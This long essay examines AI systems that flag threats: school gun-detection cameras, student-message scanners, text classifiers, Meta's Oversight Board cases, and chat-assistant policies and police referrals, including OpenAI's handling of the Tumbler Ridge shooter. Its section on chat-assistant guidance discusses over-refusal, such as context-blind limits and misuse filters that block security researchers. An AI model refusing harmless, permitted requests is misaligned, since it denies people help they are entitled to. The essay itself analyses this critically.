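ZeroEyes, a competitor, also sends suspicious images to staff at its headquarters. Walk-through scanners, such as Evolv's, instead use electromagnetic sensors at an entrance to look for weapons under clothes or in bags, where a camera cannot see them.

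An investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the people monitoring alerts for Omnilert had filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At those rates, for every 10,000 objects flagged, the district would receive about 400 alerts, and fewer than 4 would need the police.

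A lawsuit against the company calls this a false alarm rate of more than 99 percent, which is an overstatement because some of the alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. But a replica in a child's hand is harmless unless somebody reacts to it as a real gun, so a vendor can count an alert as a success when critics would call it a false alarm. Either way, an alert that reaches the district is very unlikely to involve a gunman.

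### Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was eating Doritos while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand and, according to the lawsuit, gave a 90 percent probability that a firearm was present. The company's monitoring staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds.

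The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a liaison from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
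| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The officers came with guns drawn. According to the lawsuit, they ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found a bag of chips. Allen told a local television station, "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" (quoted in Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun by school's AI security system*).

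The district's reviewers had made the right decision within two minutes. Under the district's procedures, the safety department alone decides whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts and cancellations only for information. The principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The cancellation came as a separate text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook it. Smith said she noticed it only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and the police had told her that the school grounds were clear.

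According to the lawsuit, she sent the school's officer a screenshot from the original alert. The latching alarm described earlier stays on until an operator resets it, but here the alert kept spreading after the operators had reset the alarm, because they could not cancel the screenshot. The program's guess about an object also gained authority as it was passed along. It reached the precinct as a report of an armed person, much like the false update that led most of Taylor's officers to shoot a man holding a phone.

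A member of the county police department's own staff had helped cancel the alert, and ten people in the department had received the original notification, yet the officers on their way to the school apparently didn't know about the cancellation. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified a chip bag as a gun* describes officers at the scene doubting what they had been told. The department maintained that they had responded appropriately to the information they had. That may well be true, which is why the missing news of the cancellation mattered so much.

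Omnilert told reporters that "the process functioned as intended". That is a fair description of the first two minutes, if the process was intended to have the district catch mistakes made by the software and the company's staff. The process failed in the next 17 minutes, when the response was not called off. The principal's later call was not a useful backup either, because the same reviewers could have called the police at 7:06 if the object had been a real gun.

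Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. When the software flags a student, he can usually send the principal a picture, ask who it is and contact the parents if the child was playing with a toy weapon. Stoddard says his district has had no false positives, so he must not be counting alerts for toy weapons. His arrangement still seems better, because principals only have to supply context rather than decide how to respond to a raw alert.

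### The clarinet and the costume

On December 9, 2025, ZeroEyes flagged someone in a hallway at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police (Reason's *Brickbat*, 2025). The alert described a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway" (Zalaznick, *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*). The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms but did not find the man or hear any disturbance.

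The supposed man with a weapon was a boy with a clarinet. According to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. A reviewer who saw that image without knowing about the dress-up day had good reason to worry, but any teacher in the building could have explained the costume.

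This time, dispatchers told the officer searching for a gunman, after a closer look at the footage, that the suspected weapon was probably an instrument. He could adjust, which the officers at Kenwood had no chance to do before they arrived. The software and its reviewers did worse in Florida than in Maryland, because no human check stopped the alarm before the police set out, but the outcome was much safer.

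The superintendent said the system had worked as intended. The principal told families that a student had held an instrument "as if it were a weapon", and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending. Kylee Ciullo, a parent who supports the technology, thought the principal made the detector look foolish by not mentioning the costume. She had a point, but the principal's request also made children responsible for avoiding false alarms, because they would have to learn which games could set off the detector.

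### Guns the systems missed

In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville, and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's gun-detection software, but the district said at the time that it had missed the gunman's pistol because of where he was relative to the cameras. The software did raise an alarm later, when police officers came in with their guns out. It identified their guns correctly, but the officers were there to help.

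In May 2026, a student injured by the gunman sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. The student alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on lighting, distance, camera placement and whether the weapon is in view. No court has ruled on the claim, but a camera cannot detect a gun that is out of view, and many attackers keep their guns hidden until they are ready to fire.

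Scanners at entrances are meant to fill that gap, but they also miss weapons. Education Week (2023) recounts a 2022 Vice News report that officials in one school district had passed a Glock handgun through Evolv scanners undetected and had warned their colleagues in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. The same scanners stopped students for carrying Chromebooks. Staff in Charlotte-Mecklenburg now have students hold laptops above their heads and hand over umbrellas before they walk through. This reduces the number of alarms, but a person has to check those items instead.

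Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that a school that turns down the sensitivity to avoid false alarms risks missing guns and knives. This is the ordinary trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, and a vendor's claim to have escaped it deserves suspicion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of misrepresenting how well some of its products for schools worked. Evolv settled in November 2024, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to change its marketing. It also offered to let 65 districts end their contracts early, but only five asked to. The others may have been satisfied, or they may have had no replacement for the scanners and not wanted to explain their removal to parents.

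### Software that reads what students write

Many American schools also use software that scans students' messages, documents and web searches for signs of violence or self-harm. The threat cue is a word or phrase, which usually comes with less context than camera footage because the text doesn't record the tone of a joke or the friends laughing at it.

In August 2025 the Associated Press reported the case of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her classmates had been teasing her in an online chat by calling her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. The school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged the joke, and the police arrested her the same morning. They interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

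Gaggle had detected the words as designed. Its chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product, which should let adults step in before a problem reaches the police. He said he wished the school had treated the joke as a chance to teach. But a Tennessee law passed in 2023 requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. If a school must report an alarm before it can ask the child what she meant, promising to sort out the context afterward gives her little protection, because she may already be in jail.

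The Associated Press also reported that two students in Florida typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Another program, Lightspeed Alert, detected the words, and a student journalist heard that adults took the pair away about five minutes later. Deleting a threat before anyone has read it is a strong sign that the writer has withdrawn it. But someone with a real plan might also delete a threat to hide it, so the school was right to talk to the students. It should still have considered the deletion when deciding who would talk to them.

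Published error rates are rare, and the best one comes from a public records request, not a vendor. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents over ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. That is a far better record than the gun cameras have in Baltimore County, partly because worrying messages are much more common than guns. Supporters of the software say it has helped schools reach suicidal students in time. A false alarm about suicide may lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation with a counselor, but the harm is much greater when the first adult to respond is a police officer.

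### Can human review repair the errors?

The case for sounding the alarm first depends on the person who checks it, and that person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computerized aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that reliable gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The participants were students, not trained monitors, but a review of clinical decision aids by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found a similar but smaller effect among people using them for medical decisions.

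At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers accepted a false alarm, and so did the principal. Automation bias may have played a part, since Omnilert's reviewers had seconds to decide and the image came to them already marked as a possible gun. Omnilert's spokesperson said that even people who know the object is not a gun tend to think it looks like one. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The district's reviewers overruled the machine, perhaps because they also had the video.

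Reviewers who discard 96 percent of what they see clearly don't defer to the software, but their habit of dismissing alerts could be more dangerous. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. A reviewer who has dismissed several thousand umbrellas and phones is in much the same position when a real pistol appears. This is a reason to doubt the assumption in the earlier camera example that a guard could dismiss most false alarms without ever dismissing a real gun. A company could measure how often its reviewers miss guns by slipping staged images of them into the queue.

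Frequent alarms can also desensitize the people who receive them. When a gunman approached the elementary school in Uvalde in 2022, the school's digital alert system failed to warn staff adequately, partly because of poor Wi-Fi and partly because frequent notifications had desensitized them, as Bruggeman (2022) reported in *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*. So a false alarm does harm even if nobody is searched or handcuffed. It makes the next alarm a little easier to ignore, which raises the chance of missing a real threat, the error the policy exists to prevent.

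Adding reviewers helps only if their decisions bind the people who act. At Kenwood, three qualified people canceled the alert, but one person with no authority to validate it could still set off an armed response by telephone. *Omnilert*, a campaign page by the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Overriding a cancellation would require the agreement of the designated reviewers.

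The lawyers are an interested party, but their first three proposals are hard to dispute. Six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, plenty of time to check the status of an alert. The last proposal is riskier. Reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who can see the gunman shouldn't have to convince them first. A sensible rule would let anyone report what they have seen themselves, but treat a forwarded alert only as a copy of one the reviewers have already judged.

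### Lawsuits, bills and missing figures

Baltimore County has made smaller changes. It retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including to review how many people receive alerts and to replace text messages to staff with Omnilert's app, which would show everyone an alert in the same format. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School, where staff moved students while officers searched and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

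On November 17, 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. They accuse the schools of having "unleashed this technology on their own students" without protections against false alerts, as Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*. The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, treats the case as a test of the vendor's responsibility. Omnilert can answer that it only forwarded an image to others, who judged it correctly.

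Together with the Antioch suit, the case could change how vendors set their thresholds. A company that is liable only for missed threats will prefer to flag everything, because others bear the consequences of false alarms. If it can also be liable for false alarms, it has a reason to care what happens after it sends an alert.

Legislators have mostly been moving toward more detection. By late March 2026, Georgia's bill had passed the state House, while similar bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island had not reached a full vote. Trump, the consultant, warned that states might pay for the equipment but leave schools to fund contracts, upkeep and staff. A district that can afford the cameras but not the staff to check their alerts will have no one to catch false alarms, such as a clarinet mistaken for a rifle.

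It would be easier to judge these purchases if vendors published how well their products work in schools. Omnilert and ZeroEyes have not published the following figures:

- the share of visible guns their software detects on ordinary school cameras, at various distances and in poor light
- the number of false alarms per camera, before and after human review
- how often their reviewers dismiss a real gun
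- whether errors are more common for some groups of people than for others

The last of these is still disputed in Baltimore County. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias" at Kenwood because it analyzes objects, not a person's race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not convinced, and asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about dark hands in dim light, and one incident cannot show whether this software does. Finding out would require comparing its error rates for different groups, which would still leave Davis's question about the principal open.

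The 90 percent score in the lawsuit shows why a high score alone is not enough to judge a threat. The score probably measured how much the image looked like a gun, but a principal or an officer who sees "90 percent" on a phone will take it as the chance that somebody is armed. If that reading were correct, nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a firearm. Fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts that reached the district needed the police, although the two figures are not directly comparable because other alerts may have had lower scores.

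## The case for judging words in context, in moderation and chat assistants

The Tennessee girl who joked about killing Mexicans spent a night in a cell because adults reacted to her words before asking what she meant by them. People use violent language to threaten, but also to joke, quote, protest, mourn and vent. Supporters of judging words in context want schools, moderators and chat assistants to work out which of these a speaker is doing before treating the speaker as dangerous. American courts have asked much the same question for more than fifty years.

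### What American law counts as a threat

In 1966 Robert Watts, who was 18, joined a small group discussion as a political rally near the Washington Monument was breaking up. Someone suggested he get more education before giving his views. Princeton University's *Watts v. United States* recounts that Watts replied that he had to report for his army physical that Monday and would not go. If they ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J.", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. He and his audience laughed, according to the study notes in PastPaperHero's *Watts v. United States*.

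Threatening the president's life is a federal crime, and a court convicted Watts of it. An appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that he had broken the law even if he never intended to carry out the threat (CUNY's *Case Summary Watts v. United States*). The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Watts v. United States* (1969). Prosecutors have to prove a true "threat", and Watts had offered only crude political hyperbole, during a debate and on a condition he had vowed would never be met. A filter that searched for a weapon, a named target and a wish to shoot would have found all three in his statement.

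Billy Counterman's case was harder, because he may not have understood how his words sounded. Over several years he sent Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a Colorado musician who never replied. Some were banal, and one told her to "die". According to FIRE's *Counterman v. Colorado*, he has a diagnosed mental illness and believed he and Whalen were having a conversation. The state courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and he received four and a half years in prison for stalking. In 2023 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two (Howe, *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*). Writing for the majority in *Counterman v. Colorado*, Kagan (2023) held that the state must also prove recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take his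 messages as threats of violence.

Recklessness matters much less to a moderator than to a court deciding whom to punish, because Whalen had the same reason to be afraid whatever Counterman understood, and a company can remove a message without finding its author guilty. The law of threats is also mainly about the fear and disruption that threats cause. A man who confides a murder plan to a chatbot has frightened nobody, yet he may be far more dangerous than Watts was. Moderators and chat assistants can still use the Court's method in *Watts*, which was to read the sentence together with the occasion, the condition attached to it and the audience's reaction.

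### How software scores a sentence

A simple text classifier does none of this. It gives each word a weight, which it learns from examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. It then adds up the weights in a sentence and turns the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose every sentence starts with a score of −4, "kill" adds 4, "you" adds 1, "will" adds 0.5, "never" subtracts 0.5, and all other words add nothing. These weights are invented, but the pattern is typical.

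| Sentence | Total | Score | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will kill you | 1.5 | 82% | Threatening, or joking |
| He wrote "I will kill you" and I am scared | 1.5 | 82% | Asking for help |
| I would never kill you | 0.5 | 62% | Reassuring someone |
| We mourn the people they tried to kill | 0 | 50% | Condemning violence |
| I know where you park | −3 | 5% | Possibly threatening |

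A victim who quotes a threat gets the same score as the person who made it, because the words around the quotation add nothing to the score. Negation barely lowers the score. Condemning violence raises it, because the speaker has to name the violence. The most sinister of the five sentences gets the lowest score.

Reclaimed slurs cause trouble for a similar reason. If most of the training examples that contain a slur are abusive, the slur gets a heavy weight, and the score stays high even when members of the group it targets use it affectionately with one another. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes described this effect in a 2021 article about Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that rates how "toxic" a comment is. They ran it on the Twitter posts of 80 drag performers, who often greet one another with mock insults. Perspective rated some of the performers' accounts as more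 toxic on average than those of well-known white nationalists, who can express contempt for whole peoples in polite words.

The technology behind that result is now outdated. Newer classifiers process the whole sentence and can learn that "never" reverses "kill", and a language model can also take in earlier messages and a written policy. Both can still react to the word alone if their training included too few harmless uses of it. Test suites such as HateCheck and XSTest check for this failure. Companies have also kept older tools. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists reasoning models, classifiers and blocklists among the systems that scan ChatGPT conversations. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, so it cannot take context into account.

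### What the Oversight Board has decided

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it, but it operates independently. Several of its cases depend on how to read words that would be hateful or threatening by themselves.

In 2021 an Indigenous artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional beadwork used for teaching, that told the story of the residential school at Kamloops in Canada. The work was titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", and the artist explained its meaning in the post and apologized to survivors for any pain it caused. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's automated systems flagged the post as possible hate speech, a human reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. Meta later conceded an "enforcement error". The Board called the post a clear example of counter speech, meaning speech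 that repeats hateful words in order to resist them. Both reviewers could read the artist's explanation, so human review doesn't prevent this kind of error when reviewers respond to the same cue as the software.

Facebook removed a cartoon as hate speech. It showed a sweating man with a Turkish flag for a face choosing between two buttons, one denying the Armenian genocide and the other saying that the Armenians deserved it. A majority of the Oversight Board found that the cartoon repeated those statements to condemn them, and overturned the removal. The joke is that the two statements contradict each other, and a system that judged each button separately would miss the contradiction.

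The Iranian case is closest to a threat. In July 2022, a user posted a cartoon with the slogan "marg bar... Khamenei" in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. It was aimed at Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader. The words literally mean "death to Khamenei", but when the Oversight Board reversed Meta's removal of the post, it explained that Iranians often use them to mean "down with Khamenei". The Board called the phrase "a rhetorical, political slogan, not a credible threat", as quoted in The New Arab's *Meta's oversight board allows 'Death to Khamenei' Facebook post*.

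Meta's answer, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, is the main practical objection to judging words in context. A company has little ability to know what a speaker intends, so it finds it hard to decide when calls for a leader's death are acceptable. Meta nevertheless accepted the Board's guidance on this slogan during the protests, which produced a rule about one phrase in one country at one time. Thousands of reviewers can apply such a rule consistently, but someone has to write a new one for the next uprising, and the rule would wrongly allow a post that added an official's home address and a date to the slogan.

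Lists of banned words also go out of date. Meta removed a comment on Kenyan politics because it contained "tugeges", which the company had designated as a slur. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Oversight Board found that the word should not have counted as a slur at the time.

Context sometimes counts against the speaker. Meta left up a cartoon that depicted ethnic Serbs from the Croatian town of Knin as rats, without naming them. A word filter would have missed it, but the Oversight Board ordered its removal because anyone who knew the town's history would understand the reference. The Board has found errors in both directions, though its decisions don't show how often Meta gets such posts wrong, because it chooses contested and significant cases.

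### Guidance for chat assistants

A chat assistant can ask the user what he means, so it can get context much more easily than a moderator, who usually has to judge a finished post. Both OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models to use context.

OpenAI says people bring up violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", and that it trains ChatGPT to tell these apart. The model is supposed to refuse to provide instructions or plans that could meaningfully enable violence. It may discuss violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, but should leave out operational detail. Context includes the whole conversation, because "a single message may seem harmless on its own" and still be part of a worrying pattern.

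Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats refusing a request because of its superficial features as a failure. It asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. If 1,000 people ask how long a body takes to decompose, nearly all of them are novelists, students or just curious, and the few murderers gain little from the answer. A stated purpose can change the reply in either direction. Someone who wants to reset a bank password should get help, unless he says that the account is his grandmother's and he wants to steal her money. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agree on most cases, though OpenAI puts more weight on withholding operational detail, even from people with good reasons to ask.

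In October 2026 OpenAI moved further in that direction. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them or explain how the attackers got their weapons. "These limits apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking," the company wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggests violent intent.

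OpenAI has decided not to weigh context at all for these subjects. The policy is easiest to defend for reconstructions of attacks, where a would-be imitator might gain a great deal, a historian has other sources, and anyone can lie about why they are asking. It is harder to defend when a 16-year-old asks how a burglar alarm works. Refusing would be over-refusal, which means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

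Security researchers face the same difficulty every day. An engineer testing her own company's server for weaknesses types much the same request as a thief. Separate misuse filters, which can block an exchange whatever the model would have said, may block both requests. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that an improved filter, built mainly to stop requests about weapons of mass destruction, blocked about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Even a rate that low can place a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose a filter against hacking blocks the same share of ordinary traffic, and one exchange in 1,000 comes from security researchers. If every blocked exchange were theirs, the filter would block half of their exchanges.

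### When a user says the anger has passed

Suppose a man writes to a chat assistant at midnight that he is going to kill his former business partner, who has emptied their joint account. He adds that his father's rifle is in the closet. The assistant asks where the rifle is now and whether anyone could come over.

In one version, he answers, "Forget it, I'm not angry anymore." In another, he writes twenty minutes later that he has called his sister, that she has driven over and put the rifle in the trunk of her car, and that he is going to see a lawyer on Monday about the money.

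Both replies withdraw the threat, but the second is much better evidence that he has changed course. In it, he gives a reason for the change, which is that a lawyer might get the money back. He has also put distance between himself and the means of killing, which still helps if his anger returns during the night. And he has accepted help from someone who, unlike the assistant, can see his face and take the car keys.

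The figures here are invented to illustrate how a later message changes the estimate. Suppose we estimate from a man's first messages that there is a 2 percent chance he will attack, or odds of 1 to 49. People who have calmed down might write "forget it" only twice as often as people who still mean it, because both have reasons to end the conversation. The odds then fall to 1 to 98, or about 1 percent. If people who have calmed down send the detailed reply 20 times as often as people who still mean it, the odds instead fall to 1 to 980, or about 0.1 percent. By the thresholds used earlier, the man who writes "forget it" still warrants a question, while the man who sends the detailed reply warrants hardly more than a second look.

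A bare retraction is still some evidence that there is no threat. Most people who say they were only venting are telling the truth, and an assistant that demanded proof from all of them would teach them to say nothing next time. The assistant can usually learn more by asking one more question, such as whether the rifle is still in the closet. The retraction is weaker evidence if the assistant has just mentioned the police, since the man would then have a reason to take back his words whatever he intended. It counts for very little if he goes on to ask what time his partner's office closes. He could also have invented the sister, and an assistant that sees only text has no way to check.

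### Between ignoring it and calling the police

The assistant, and the company that runs it, can do many things short of reporting the man.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost if the user is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a direct question | He is angry but has mentioned no plan | A moment's awkwardness |
| Urge him to move away from the weapon and call a friend or a helpline | He mentions a weapon or a target | He may feel patronized |
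| Keep talking, but refuse help that an attacker could use | The retraction is bare, or his next request doesn't fit it | He loses a useful answer |
| Pass the chat to a human reviewer | The pattern continues across several chats | A stranger reads his private thoughts |
| Alert a parent or a contact he has chosen | He needs someone with him | Embarrassment, or worse if that person is part of the problem |
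| End the chat or pause the account | He keeps returning to violence and won't be drawn away | He loses a conversation that may have been calming him |
| Report him to the police | There is a serious risk of violence soon | Officers at the door, perhaps with guns drawn |

The company can take these steps in parallel and call off the later ones if there is a credible change. For the rest of the night, the assistant might keep refusing to discuss the partner's schedule while helping the man draft a letter to his lawyer.

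OpenAI already uses or plans most of these responses. In a post of October 30, 2026, it announced stricter answers when recent chats contain warning signs, and said ChatGPT can end a chat when a user is fixating on violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the post does not define a warning sign, or report how many chats ChatGPT has ended or how many adults the age-prediction system has wrongly treated as minors. Ending a chat seems the most doubtful of the new measures. Police trying to talk a man down do not leave because he is still angry, and a user whom ChatGPT cuts off can open another chatbot that asks him no questions.

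Telling someone close to the user may be better, if it works. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can already receive alerts. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that its testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts. Those tests concerned danger to the user, so alerts about violence toward others may work better or worse.

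### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

The case against patience is real. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The authorities say she then went to a school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

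O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the shooter's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 that staff had considered a referral (*ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). After the police released her name, the company discovered that she had opened a second account and gave it to the police.

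Accounts of what happened inside OpenAI conflict. According to one lawsuit, the system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning". People present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who denies that the head of that department took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. His quoted statement does not address whether the investigators recommended telling the police.

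Without the chats, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers misjudged what she wrote or judged it correctly under too strict a rule. British Columbia's attorney general, who announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in September, said the company had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI's own explanation suggests that the rule was at fault, since O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today, but this is also the less embarrassing explanation for OpenAI.

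Either way, the reviewers stood down because the evidence of planning fell short, not because they believed someone who had taken back a threat. O'Leary's letter mentions no change of heart. The ban then removed the evidence but left the danger in place, out of sight.

### How the referral rule changed

Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes OpenAI's earlier practice, under which a reviewer who found an imminent threat to other people could report it to the police. The current test, a risk that is "imminent and credible", sounds almost the same, but the evidence that can satisfy it has changed. Reviewers may now refer someone who has not discussed a target, a means and a time, because people planning violence do not necessarily tell a chatbot all three. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

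O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria several months before the letter. If so, the company may have lowered its threshold before the shooting, when it had already closed an account that would have met the new one. The letter promises better detection of people who come back after a ban, but does not mention rechecking old bans. A company that lowers its threshold ought to recheck them, at least for the most serious cases.

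OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. It has published neither the outcomes nor a figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the new rule changed. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 said in a given week that he wanted to kill somebody, that would be 9,000 people, and reporting all of them would mean about 600 times as many referrals. Nearly all of those people would be harmless. Some would meet officers who had heard only that a man was threatening to kill, and others would stop confiding in anyone.

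The families in Tumbler Ridge can reply that nobody is asking OpenAI to report 9,000 people a week. Reviewers had already judged this account serious enough to ban, and at that stage a referral would have burdened one person while eight lives were at stake. The police can also find out what a chat company can't, such as whether there are guns in the house. Reporting earlier makes even more sense if the first visitor is a trained counselor or an unarmed officer. This argument is persuasive for accounts that a human reviewer has judged dangerous, but it does not justify sending the police every message that a filter flags.

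The referral system worked in a Florida case where the facts were easier to judge. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed the places she often went, and described waiting for her in a gym parking lot, shooting her if she rejected him, and then killing himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. Even if that is true, OpenAI was right to report him, because he had given a target, a method and a deadline, and OpenAI had no way to check whether he owned guns. His messages would probably have met the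 stricter rule too.

Referral rules also need enough people to apply them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. A retraction sent twenty minutes after a threat helps little if the reviewer sees only the flagged message, or sees both a week late. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two referrals to the police by Anthropic within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either.

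Some critics would take the decision away from the companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that only the people who profit from these safety systems check them, and he favors requiring companies to report violent threats. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Owen and Hayes, proposes that Canada cover chatbots in its planned online harms law. An outside authority could set a consistent threshold and check the results. But the rules would need careful drafting, because a duty as strict as the one Tennessee places on its schools would send the police to the man even though his sister already has the rifle in her car.

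## Can play and ritual be told apart from attack?

Judging an act in context works only if an observer can find what makes it harmless. Play and ritual are good tests of this because both can look just like an attack.

### The message "this is play"

In 1952 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson watched two young monkeys at a zoo in San Francisco. They were acting much as fighting monkeys do, yet it was obvious to him, and apparently to them, that they were not fighting. In a 1955 essay, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972), he argued that animals can play like this only if they exchange signals about their other signals, such as one that means "this is play". A playful nip stands for a bite, but it does not mean, as a bite would, that a fight has begun.

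If animals have to signal to each other that they are playing, an observer may be able to recognize the signal too. A dog that wants to play often bows, crouching on its forelegs with its rear in the air. In *Play Signals as Punctuation* (1995), the biologist Marc Bekoff recorded when dogs, wolves and coyotes bowed during play that was already under way. He was most interested in bites with a rapid side-to-side shake of the head, which these animals also use in fights and on prey. Such a bite came immediately before or after 74 percent of bows in dogs, 79 percent in wolf pups and 92 percent in coyote pups. Ordinary bites, gentle mouthing and standing over a partner together accounted for only 6 to 15 percent of bows.

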